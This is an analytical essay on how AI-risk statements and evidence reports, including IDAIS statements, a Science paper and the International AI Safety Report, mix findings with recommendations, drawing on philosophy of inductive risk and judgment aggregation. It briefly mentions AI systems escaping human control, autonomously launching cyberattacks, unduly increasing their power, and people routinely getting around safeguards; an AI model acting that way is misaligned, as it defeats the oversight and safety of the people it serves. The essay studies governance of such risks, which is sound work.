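The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) is a Chinese news page that includes the English text of the statement. The statement has a narrower subject than before, the use of AI by criminals, terrorists and other people outside government to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Loss of control over AI, the main topic in Shanghai, comes up only at the end as one of the "broader set of risks ahead".

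This statement also gives the most detail about its factual premises. The signatories write that AI systems can now finish in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They write that in two years the best systems have gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts in biology to outperforming them at tasks such as writing laboratory protocols and finding out why an experiment failed. They are more cautious about beginners, saying that systems from mid-2025 could help them with "some steps" of laboratory work. They also write that people routinely get around current safeguards, and are particularly critical of the safeguards on "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify.

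On cyberattacks, the signatories ask governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They want a "legal compact" to set these rules because they do not think voluntary commitments are enough. They also ask developers to let trusted defenders use a powerful new model early, so that defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers find them, and to verify the identity of people who use the most dangerous capabilities.

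For biology, they recommend removing dangerous knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, although they concede that this would only slow the spread of that knowledge. They also call for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders, and for tiered government oversight, similar to the safety levels that biological laboratories already use.

In Beijing in 2024, the signatories wanted no AI system to be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In London in 2026, they assumed that systems have formidable offensive abilities and focused on who gets to use them. They may think that no system has crossed the Beijing line, since it covers only autonomous attacks. But the London statement does not mention the line, which suggests that they no longer expect to prevent AI systems from having this capability.

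### The *Science* paper

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* has 25 authors, six of whom had signed the Oxford statement. The others include Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Some have industry ties, disclosed in the acknowledgments. Jeff Clune, for instance, advises Google DeepMind. The paper has more than 90 references, so readers can check its premises in a way the Oxford statement does not allow.

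Bengio and colleagues report that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, and that technology companies had the cash for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. Only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They are not certain where this leads, but their main premise is that people must take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans in many critical domains "within the current decade or the next".

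The most specific demand, made in the *Science* paper, is that one third of AI research budgets go to "safety and ethical use". The paper calls that share comparable to what companies and public funders spend on making AI more capable. The category includes research on bias and on the values of the many populations that AI will affect, as well as research on keeping AI under control, so a company might reach one third without doing much about extreme risks. The paper justifies the figure only with the phrase "given the stakes" and doesn't explain why it should be a third rather than a fifth or a half.

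The remaining demands are about regulation. Developers would have to give auditors deep access to their models, report incidents, and register key information about their most advanced systems. Governments would protect whistleblowers and monitor the use of supercomputers. Small models and low-risk academic research should face few hurdles.

The demand for safety cases is the most fully argued. In the *Science* paper, a safety case is a structured argument, made up of falsifiable claims, that a system will stay within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already write them. Bengio and colleagues would put this burden on developers because tests are unreliable and because governments may not be able to hire enough experts quickly to find the dangers themselves. Governments would still set the limits, employ people to assess the arguments and hold developers liable for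 claims that proved false. The Venice statement sets a higher standard, since its definition requires an analysis that would convince the scientific community as a whole. Experts disagree about how the dangers arise, so hardly any analysis of a very advanced system would meet that standard, and the definition, read literally, might amount to a ban.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" says that governments should be able to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, limit the role of autonomous AI in society, and halt development or release until protections are ready. It asks governments to build the legal powers and expertise to do this, but does not ask them to halt anything now.

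Because laws take time to write, the *Science* paper asks major AI companies for interim *if-then commitments*, which are promises to take specific safety measures if their systems reach specific dangerous capabilities. It also calls for outsiders to scrutinise the promises and for regulators to use the best of them to write standards for everyone. Two years later, the London signatories preferred a legal compact, which suggests that they thought the voluntary stage had gone on long enough.

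### Prescribing without agreement on the risks

Bengio and colleagues note that experts lack a consensus on extreme risks, but they still offer what they call "a comprehensive plan". They chose several of its measures to suit people who disagree about those risks.

If-then rules are the clearest example of a policy that people can support despite disagreeing about how fast AI will advance. Someone who expects slow progress can accept a strict rule that applies only to very dangerous systems, because they don't expect it to take effect for years. Someone who expects rapid progress can accept the same rule because they expect it to apply soon. Under the Science paper's proposal, the requirements also relax if progress slows. Safety cases have a similar advantage because developers of less capable systems would have little to prove.

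Spending a third of research budgets on safety is different, because companies and funders would have to pay now, whether or not the danger ever arrives. Giving auditors access from the start of development also imposes an immediate burden. The authors justify both measures by claiming that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation".

The paper's reasoning can be written as a calculation, though the paper does not include one. Let *C* be the cost of preparing, *p* the probability that the danger arrives, and *L* the loss that preparation would avert if it did. Preparing is worthwhile on average if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If the loss is a hundred times the cost, a probability above 1% is enough, so an expert who puts the probability at 5% and another who puts it at 50% should both want to prepare. Experts can therefore agree to act without agreeing on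 the risk, as long as they all think the probability is high enough.

Bengio's team leaves the evidence dilemma to policymakers in the *International AI Safety Report*, but in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues argue for preparing early. They point out that people took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that "for AI, decades could be too long". Research, recruitment and international negotiation are all slow. A government that starts them after a dangerous system appears cannot recover the years it spent waiting, while one that starts too early can usually stop. On cyberattacks, the London signatories think that "some damage is now likely, as preparation has lagged".

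The argument has weak points. *L* counts only the harm that a measure would prevent, and an audit that misses the danger prevents none. *C* includes more than money, since licensing could protect large companies from smaller competitors and a halt could delay the medical advances that the authors expect from AI. Early rules can be hard to undo once companies and regulators have organised around them, so stopping may be harder than the argument assumes. The automatic triggers and the exemptions for small models address some of these problems. Even if every premise is right, the argument supports preparing in general, but it cannot show that one third is the right share or that safety cases are better than some other rule.

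### Who must act, how much and by when

Most of the demands specify who should act, usually a broad class such as "states", "governments" or "frontier AI developers". The London statement is more specific and assigns a particular responsibility for coordination to the United States and China. The Beijing statement is sometimes less clear about who should act. Its signatories write, "We should immediately implement domestic registration", although almost none of them had the authority to do so.

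| Document | Demand | Who should act | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Spend on safety research | Leading developers; government agencies | At least one third of AI research and development; public funding in the same proportion | None |
| Beijing | Register models and training runs | "We", in effect governments | Thresholds left open | "Immediately" |
| Beijing | Spend on safety research | Developers and government funders | At least one third of AI research budgets | None |
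| *Science* | Spend on safety and ethical use | Major technology companies and public funders | At least one third of AI research budgets | None |
| *Science* | Make if-then commitments | Major AI companies | Capabilities left to the companies | "Promptly" |
| *Science* | Build the capacity to license and halt development | Governments | None | "Now" |
| Venice | Create safety and verification funds | States, philanthropists, companies and experts | "A significant fraction" of global AI research spending | None |
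| Shanghai | Agree on verifiable red lines | The international community | None | None |
| London | Test dangerous models and delay release where needed | Governments and developers | Thresholds left open | None |
| London | Require screening of DNA and RNA orders | Governments and relevant experts | All orders, in effect | "An immediate priority" |

The only numerical target, one third, appears in the three texts from October 2023 to May 2024. The Venice signatories replaced it with a looser phrase, and the London signatories asked only for "sustained investment". Nobody has explained the change publicly. A group that grows to include officials and company staff may find it harder to agree on a number.

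None of these documents sets a calendar deadline for any demand. By contrast, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a separate appeal from 2025, asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The most precise date in the IDAIS texts is in the London signatories' forecast about cyberattacks, which runs to about April 2027.

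## Can a report on the evidence avoid giving advice?

Scientists can leave recommendations out of a report, as the founding rules of the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN Panel require, but leaving out values is harder. Since the 1950s, philosophers have argued that scientists who accept a claim have already judged, knowingly or not, how bad it would be to be wrong. If so, even a report containing only findings would depend on opinions about what matters, and both of the AI reports contain more than findings.

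### How much evidence is enough?

The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He assumes that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

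One of Rudner's examples is the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient. A mistake could kill people, so we would want to be very confident before accepting it. Another is the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, which we could accept with much less confidence. Statisticians face the same choice when they set a significance level. A researcher who uses the conventional 5% level accepts that, where there is no real effect, about one test in twenty will seem to find one. The mathematics does not show that this is the right rate. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

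Philosophers call this chance of error *inductive risk*. Rudner was concerned with the point at which a scientist accepts or rejects a conclusion. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive risk and values in science* (2000), argued that the same problem arises earlier, when scientists produce and interpret their data. Her examples come from research on dioxins, which are toxic industrial by-products. Pathologists look for tumours on slides of rat liver, and some slides are borderline. Counting the borderline cases as tumours makes dioxins look more dangerous, and a reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell whether the pathologists did so.

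The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* contains a claim much like the one about the drug. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues discuss scenarios in which AI systems escape everyone's control, and write that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". In the same paragraph they warn that tests can miss dangerous capabilities, but they evidently thought the evidence was strong enough to leave out "probably". Someone who had read the same studies might have kept the word if they were more afraid of losing control of AI, or dropped it years ago if they were more worried about needless alarm.

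### Leaving the decision to others

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey accepted much of this reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) argues that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should state how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do.

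His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to know whether to give it to a child, and a vet wants to know whether to give it to a pet monkey. The hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify who will receive it. If the scientist declares the vaccine safe by the vet's standard, the doctor may take too great a risk, but if the scientist applies the doctor's standard, the monkey may go without a vaccine worth giving.

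Jeffrey gives no figures for the vaccine, but made-up ones can illustrate his method. Let *p* be the probability that the batch is free of live virus, *B* the benefit of vaccinating if it is, and *H* the harm if it isn't. Vaccinating is worthwhile on average if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means *p* must be greater than *H* / (*B* + *H*). If the harm to the monkey would be ten times the benefit, the vet needs a probability above about 91%. If the harm to the child would be a thousand times the benefit, the doctor needs a probability above about 99.9%. If the scientist reports 99%, the vet should vaccinate and the doctor should wait. Both can use the scientist's figure, and the scientist doesn't have to weigh harm to a child against harm to a monkey.

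Some AI developers behaved in roughly this way in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. The companies did not have to accept that the models would help, because the possibility was enough to justify the safeguards. A government could consistently think that the same possibility did not justify a ban.

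Bengio and colleagues also explicitly leave some value judgements to others. They write that the benefits of letting anyone download models too weak to be dangerous may outweigh the added risk, depending on the decision-maker's "risk tolerance".

Rudner anticipated Jeffrey's proposal and objected that stating a probability of 99% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 99%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than any others. This leaves it rather unclear what scientists are doing when they report a probability. Jeffrey considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and conceded that those difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations without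 giving their probability.

The objection may matter less in practice than in theory, since the doctor and the vet would rarely act differently if the number were 98.9%. Douglas's argument is a more serious problem, because researchers have to decide how to classify the borderline slides before anyone can calculate a probability, and they cannot pass on every such decision to the reader.

Katie Steele gives another answer to Jeffrey in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. She grants that Rudner's critics were right about his original argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of her case concerns the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. On the climate panel's scale of likelihoods, for example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. An adviser whose estimate is between 60% and 75% has to decide whether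 to use the word, and it would be strange to decide without thinking about which mistake would be worse.

According to Dressel (2022), many specialists have given up the ideal of value-free science, and inductive risk is one of their main reasons. Other reasons that Douglas describes in *Values in Science* are feminist research on how social structures have shaped science and doubts about whether anyone can cleanly separate scientific values, such as accuracy, from other values.

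Jeffrey's advice could still improve the AI reports, because a stated probability leaves more of the judgement to the reader than a flat claim does. In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030, but they give no odds. A policymaker who needs a probability to decide whether early preparation is worthwhile cannot get one from "plausible", which could mean 5% or 50%.

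### Neutral, or merely not prescriptive

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has faced this problem for longer than the AI panels, because it claims to be neutral about policy as well as non-prescriptive. In *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising* (2017), the philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown argue that the panel cannot solve the problem by leaving value judgements to policymakers, because too many of them are built into its scientists' work. For example, estimates of what climate change will cost depend on how much weight the economist gives to people who will be alive in 2100.

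Roger Pielke, a political scientist, offers a more modest ideal in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An *issue advocate* tries to narrow a policymaker's choice to one option, while an *honest broker* sets out the range of options, including ones the broker dislikes, and leaves the choice open. Pielke is particularly critical of scientists who push a policy while claiming only to report the science. An honest broker still needs values, at least to decide which options to include, but readers can check the list for omissions.

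A writer can use a value judgement to conclude that a danger is real and still leave readers to decide whether to act on it. Inductive risk is therefore a bigger problem for neutrality than for the ban on recommendations.

In their chapter on risk management, Bengio and colleagues come fairly close to being honest brokers. They list several dozen practices and safeguards, often giving both strengths and weaknesses. They note, for example, that filtering dangerous material out of training data works, but that filters make errors and are hard to apply to very large datasets. On international coordination, they describe the harms that cross borders and the drawbacks of cooperating, which include lost sovereignty and less room for countries to experiment. But nearly everything on their list is a way of reducing risk, so a government that would accept more risk in return for faster progress will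 find fewer options there.

### Testing the sentences

Classifying sentences shows how closely each report follows its rules. The examples below come from the United Nations Panel's section on governance and its closing chapter on gaps, and from the risk management chapter, executive summary and conclusion of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

| Wording | Source | Kind of sentence | What else a reader must accept |
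|---|---|---|---|
| "AI capabilities are increasing faster than the ability to measure them" | United Nations | Finding | Nothing |
| "Closing the digital divide will require new mechanisms" | United Nations | Conditional | To treat it as advice, that the divide is worth closing |
| "The unit of evaluation must be the deployed system" | United Nations | Conditional, worded as a command | That evaluators want to know how AI behaves in use, and that the extra testing is worth its cost |
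| "Further investigation is needed" (on the AI supply chain) | United Nations | Research priority | That this subject deserves money and time |
| "A balanced approach to AI governance would draw on a wide instrument spectrum" | United Nations | Recommendation, worded as a description | That governments should combine binding laws with voluntary measures |
| "more sustained processes are needed" (on international dialogue) | United Nations | Recommendation | That more dialogue is worth the effort |
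| "Layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management" | Bengio and colleagues | Conditional | To treat it as advice, that robustness is worth the cost |
| "improving but insufficient" (on risk management techniques) | Bengio and colleagues | Finding, with an unstated standard | Some view of how much risk is acceptable |
| "should not release models without evaluating risks" | Bengio and colleagues | Recommendation | That developers of downloadable models ought to avoid catastrophic harm, even at the price of delay |

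Of these examples, the UN Panel's sentence about a balanced approach contains the advice that is hardest to spot, though it may be unintentional. Grammatically, the sentence only describes a balanced approach, which would combine binding legislation, sector-specific rules and supervised trials with codes of ethics, voluntary commitments and technical standards. But hardly anyone favours an unbalanced approach, so the description works as a recommendation. A government that relied on voluntary commitments alone could not accept it without criticising its own policy. The executive summary defines "balanced" as assessing the data without undue optimism or pessimism, but the governance section uses the word for a mixture of policies, and no data could show that a mixture is balanced.

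They are more direct about dialogue. They write that platforms for structured dialogue between AI developers, member states and scientists "are critical", though they don't say what for. They call each of the existing venues, including the AI summits, standards bodies and an industry forum, "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and describe a platform based at the United Nations as "one promising option". This is advice about which institution should host the dialogue, and it comes from a panel that the United Nations created. The advice is mild, since the words "one" and "option" keep it from being a demand, and few governments would object to it.

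Nine of the section's twelve key points cite published work. The three that don't, on the balanced approach, platforms for dialogue and the UN-based platform, are also the three that come closest to recommending something. The members write in the closing chapter that evidence on how well governance instruments work in the real world "remains thin", so it is hard to see how they could know that a wide mixture is better than a narrow one, though they may have thought all three points too obvious to need support.

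In the rest of the closing chapter, the members mostly describe what nobody knows yet, such as whether productivity gains on particular tasks will add up to gains for whole economies. The next steps they list are their own plans and require nothing of governments. Neither the governance section nor the closing chapter specifies who must act and by how much.

Bengio and colleagues usually avoid giving advice in other ways. Sometimes they turn it into a question, as when their discussion of how society could prepare for AI-related shocks ends with the challenge of deciding "whether or how" to fund the preparations. They also report other people's advice. For example, they write that researchers have argued that outside audits could strengthen risk management, and even a reader who opposes audits can agree that researchers have said so. The UN Panel's members do the same when they write that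 researchers "consistently advocate" safety tests before anyone publishes a model. Both techniques follow the rule against giving advice, although the writers still choose which questions to ask and whose advice to report.

The sentence with an outright "should" comes from the 2026 section on open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues write that developers should not release such models without evaluating the risks, using both the tests that closed models get and additional ones. The sentence opens with "To avoid catastrophic harm", so it can be read as a conditional, and it addresses developers, while the Report's rule concerns policy recommendations. It is still hard to reconcile with the conclusion's statement that the Report "is not prescriptive about what should be done". It may be a slip, and it does little harm, since very few people think that developers should release dangerous models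 untested.

The word "insufficient" brings back inductive risk. In their conclusion, Bengio and colleagues write that contributors disagree about how far current safeguards and risk management practices "will prove adequate". A few lines later they list core findings on which contributors largely agree, including that current risk management techniques are insufficient. The two statements are consistent if the first is about future systems and the second about present ones. But "insufficient" means insufficient for something, and they do not say for what. In the risk management chapter they ask what level of risk is acceptable and, properly, do not answer. Without an answer, a reader cannot tell how much better the techniques would have to be.

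### How readers turn findings into advice

A summary may turn even a carefully worded finding into a recommendation. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank that tracks international negotiations, wrote in a news item on the 2026 edition, "For robust risk management, the report recommends layering multiple approaches." Bengio and colleagues had written that layering "offers" more robust risk management. IISD did keep the goal in the sentence, and for a reader who shares that goal, there is little difference between learning that something works and being advised to do it.

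A more important change in the same item is that IISD says the report "calls for" strengthening critical infrastructure, developing tools to detect AI-generated content and building institutions' capacity to respond to new threats. Bengio and colleagues had written that measures to build resilience "include" these three, and elsewhere they warn that there is little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against harms from AI. Someone who read only the news item would think that over 100 experts had endorsed three policies, when they had only listed them as examples.

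The United Nations has done something similar with its own Panel's work. *AI explained* (Dickinson, 2026), an article for the UN's news service, fairly summarises the Panel as concluding that rules for using AI safely are struggling to keep up with the technology. But its full headline is "AI explained: Why the world needs to act now". The headline follows from that summary only if acting early is better than waiting for evidence, a choice the Panel left to policymakers. António Guterres had taken the same step at the launch, when he told governments not to wait.

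Guterres was entitled to give that advice, since the rule binds the Panel, not the Secretary-General. Journalists also need headlines, and a dilemma makes a poor one. But a summary would be harder to turn into a call for action if its writers stated the goal, the cost and the strength of the evidence beside each measure. It would also be longer, and busy readers might be less likely to finish it.

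### The complaint that the UN Panel smoothed over disagreement

One week after the launch, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They complain that the Panel's members present "a smoothed broad consensus", although its mandate is to document disagreements as well as agreement. They argue that forty experts from different fields and regions are bound to disagree, and that such a panel is valuable because it can show where they do.

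They are not hostile to the idea of the Panel. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it, as the article discloses. But they overstate one piece of evidence by quoting the disclaimer as saying that "no member endorses every point". The original says that no member "is expected to endorse" every point, which is compatible with every member agreeing to everything.

The complaint about disagreement is partly right. The closing chapter of the United Nations Panel's *Preliminary Report* lists seven areas where the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including effects on jobs and the risk that AI will help people to make biological weapons. It also explains why some experts in the wider field disagree. Forecasts of productivity differ, for example, because economists make different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI. But the report does not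 show where the Panel's 40 members themselves disagreed, or how strong the evidence had to be before they included a claim.

Tucker and colleagues also ask why the Panel's members gave more prominence to the most advanced AI systems and to catastrophic risk than to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They point out that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. They do not question those members' integrity, but they want the Panel to explain how it chose and ranked its subjects. The imbalance is debatable, since the *Preliminary Report* has substantial sections on children, human rights and neglected languages. The criticism about the missing explanation is stronger, because the members write only that they focus on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, and deciding which ones are pressing is partly a question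 of values.

Rudner thought that choosing what to study was weak evidence for his case, because critics could reply that the choice comes before the science starts. That reply may be good enough for laboratory research, but it is less convincing for a report to governments, because governments may well spend their time on the subjects the report covers.

Tucker and colleagues also worry about the consequences of a finding. They think that by describing existing governance as inadequate for the most advanced models, the Panel's members obscure the value of rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act, and may push states towards reckless interventions. Their example is the US order that forced Anthropic to disable two of its models for 18 days in June 2026, though the *Preliminary Report* cannot have caused that, since it came out afterwards. They are asking the Panel to consider what might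 happen if people believe a claim, as Rudner thought scientists already do.

Tucker and colleagues find it unclear whether states can filter the Panel's findings, but the UN has partly answered this by saying that the findings need no UN approval. Their objection that the Panel relies on evidence from the companies it assesses is harder to dismiss. The Panel's members warn that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, and Tucker and colleagues reply that the Panel's own claims about AI capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. One of their examples is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. This example is weaker than they suggest, because the estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and is not a developer.

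They propose that the Panel publish records of its discussions and its method, including what counts as consensus and how it treats minority views. They also want it to present competing positions with a consistent vocabulary for how strong the evidence is. They ask member states and the UN Secretariat to manage conflicts of interest through a standing committee and to pool the Panel's funding so that no donor can be linked to a particular result.

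The requested consistent vocabulary would let readers apply their own standard of proof, which is close to what Jeffrey wanted. The requested explanation of priorities is closer to Rudner's view that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about their value judgements. Publishing records of the discussions is the riskiest proposal because, although it would let outsiders check how the members reached their conclusions, it would also show a government which of its nationals had argued for a finding it disliked.

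## Why can experts agree on an action but not on the reasons for it?

If the UN published records of its Panel's discussions, as Tucker and colleagues want, readers might find members accepting the same sentence for quite different reasons. People also support the same action for different reasons. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, gives a good example. It is a joint essay by two groups of writers who disagree sharply about the future of AI.

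Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Yet all five, along with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, agreed that developers of the most advanced systems should have to disclose their safety measures. They also want independent auditors to examine systems during and after training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

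Experts sometimes support the same action for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor support research on *alignment* (getting AI systems to behave in line with people's values and expectations) because they see it as helpful alongside other ways of controlling AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also support it, but they think it will be extremely important, because they expect the other controls to fail as systems become superhuman.

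Experts can agree on a forecast and still disagree about timelines. The whole group expected that AI able to do virtually everything the best humans can do would probably not arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed because they did not expect it any time soon. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed "only barely", since their median estimates were 2030, 2035 and 2033.

### Why cheap measures win more support

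A fuller version of the decision rule for early preparation shows how far this sort of agreement can stretch. Let *p* still be the probability that the danger arrives and *C* the cost of a measure, but let *L* be the whole loss and *s* the share of it that the measure would avert. Taking the measure is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*.

Suppose two experts are considering two hypothetical measures against a possible loss of 1,000 units. One expert puts the probability of the loss at 0.1% and the other puts it at 10%.

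| Measure | Cost | Share of loss averted | Expected benefit at 0.1% | Expected benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.5 | 60% | 0.6 (worth it) | 60 (worth it) |
| Expensive | 50 | 90% | 0.9 (not worth it) | 90 (worth it) |

The two experts' estimates of the danger's probability differ a hundredfold, but both should back the cheap measure, which is worth its cost at any probability above about 0.08%. The expensive measure is worth its cost only above about 5.6%, so only the expert with the higher estimate should back it. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney argues for cheap measures by pointing out that people buy fire extinguishers without expecting a fire.

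Experts who agree about the danger can also disagree about what to do. Suppose two experts put the probability at 10%, but the first thinks the expensive measure would cost 50 and the second thinks it would cost 200, perhaps because the second worries more about delayed medical advances. Both expect a benefit of 90, so the first supports the measure and the second opposes it. Someone who saw only their votes would probably conclude, wrongly, that the second expert thought AI was safe.

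The rule compares a measure with doing nothing, so experts who support a measure may also stop supporting it once another is in place. Suppose governments have already adopted the cheap measure, and the expensive one would avert 90% of the remaining loss. An expert who puts the probability at 10% now expects a remaining loss of 40. The expensive measure would remove 36 of that, less than its cost of 50. Campaigners who start with the cheap measure may therefore lose some of their support for the expensive one.

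Very large stakes can make these differences irrelevant, but only if everyone agrees which measures improve the odds. *Radical Optionality* argues that if AI may soon bring a change as big as the Industrial Revolution, virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds, even marginally, is worth its cost. With a loss of a million units, even the expert at 0.1% expects a benefit of 900 from the expensive measure. But someone who thinks that licensing would leave powerful AI in too few hands, and so make a disaster worse, would give *s* a negative value. For that person, higher stakes are a reason to oppose licensing more strongly.

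In the joint essay, the two sides agreed mostly on measures that are much less burdensome than slowing AI down. They still disagree about more burdensome preparation. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, objects to giving some risks low priority by labeling them "speculative" and to not preparing for risks that aren't immediate enough. Narayanan and Kapoor devote a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find.

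### How a majority can reject what its own findings imply

Pooling the judgements of several experts creates a further problem, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with more than one judge. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed that it can affect any group whose judgements depend on one another.

In one of their examples, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, perhaps a guard against electrocution. Each will vote for it only if they think the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Three employees each doubt a different one of these points, so each point has a two-to-one majority, but all three vote against the guard.

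The same thing can happen with AI licensing. In the invented case below, three experts agree that governments should license advanced AI only if the danger is serious and licensing would reduce it.

| Expert | Is the danger serious? | Would licensing reduce it? | Should governments license? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

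No expert has made a mistake. A majority accepts each premise, but only A is in both majorities. List and Pettit distinguish two ways for a group to decide. In a *premise-driven* procedure, members vote on each premise and the group accepts the conclusion that follows. In a *conclusion-driven* procedure, members reason privately and vote only on the conclusion.

An evidence review resembles the premise-driven procedure, except that the group stops before drawing the conclusion. If these three experts wrote one by majority vote on each claim, a reader could reasonably infer that they favoured licensing. A signed statement resembles the conclusion-driven procedure, and only one of the three would sign a statement calling for licensing.

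List and Pettit note that the paradox can also arise when any one of several reasons is enough. Suppose three other experts would each support mandatory audits if they accepted any one of three reasons, and each accepts a different one.

| Expert | To stop terrorists misusing AI? | To prevent loss of control? | To catch faults that harm customers? | Should the law require audits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
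| D | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| E | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| F | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

All three experts would sign a statement demanding audits. But if they wrote an evidence review that left out every claim most of them rejected, it would contain no reason for audits.

The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always turn consistent individual judgements into complete and consistent group judgements while meeting three modest conditions. The procedure must work for any combination of consistent individual views, give every member equal weight, and settle each question in the same way, using only the members' views on that question. A group therefore has to give up completeness, consistency or one of the three conditions. The Chair's final say over the *International AI Safety Report*, for example, gives up equal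 weight.

Requiring more than a bare majority reduces the problem but does not remove it. The case for independent audits in the Oxford statement needs at least five premises beyond the finding that tests can miss dangers. Imagine a panel of 40, the size of the UN Panel, in which 32 members accept each premise. Most people would call that 80% a broad consensus. But if a different eight members reject each premise, every member rejects one, and nobody accepts the whole argument. If the rejections were spread at random, about 13 members would accept all five premises.

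Real experts' doubts probably overlap more than that. Someone who thinks the danger is small may also doubt that developers need to be compelled by law, and if the same eight members rejected everything, the other 32 would accept the whole argument. List and Pettit also deal only with yes-or-no judgements, while members of a real panel can hold a view tentatively and change their minds during discussion. Still, a reader who combines a panel's findings into a recommendation cannot assume that most of its members would endorse it.

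### Agreements without a shared theory

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that societies depend on people agreeing on what to do without fully agreeing on why. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls these *incompletely theorized agreements*. For example, people may want the law to protect endangered species because they feel an obligation to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure species might provide a medicine. They can support the same law without settling which reason is right.

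Sunstein was mainly interested in judges, who have to decide many cases quickly and keep working with colleagues whose deepest beliefs they may reject. He advises using the least abstract principle that will decide the case, whereas people looking for agreement often make their wording vaguer. Judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment can still agree on a 60 mph speed limit and on whether a particular driver broke it.

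Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). The field seemed split between researchers concerned with AI's near-term effects and researchers concerned with its long-term ones, and Stix and Maas proposed that both groups could cooperate on policy through such an agreement.

But Sunstein also describes agreements in which people share a general principle and disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. Legislators have often been able to create regulatory agencies only by agreeing on words such as "feasible" or "a margin of safety", and Sunstein points out that people who were not parties to the agreement then have to decide what these words mean. The Beijing red line against AI systems that "unduly" increase their power is an agreement of this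 sort, because a regulator would have to decide what "unduly" covers.

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy could be stable when its citizens would always hold conflicting religious and moral beliefs. He answered that they could support the same political principles for different reasons. In his example, one person accepts basic liberties because their faith teaches toleration, another because of a moral philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, and a third because they think the political values involved normally outweigh any others.

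Rawls distinguished this from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it is convenient. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that a ruler should suppress false doctrine, so they would tolerate each other only while neither side was strong enough to win. His test is whether people would still support the agreement if their own side became dominant.

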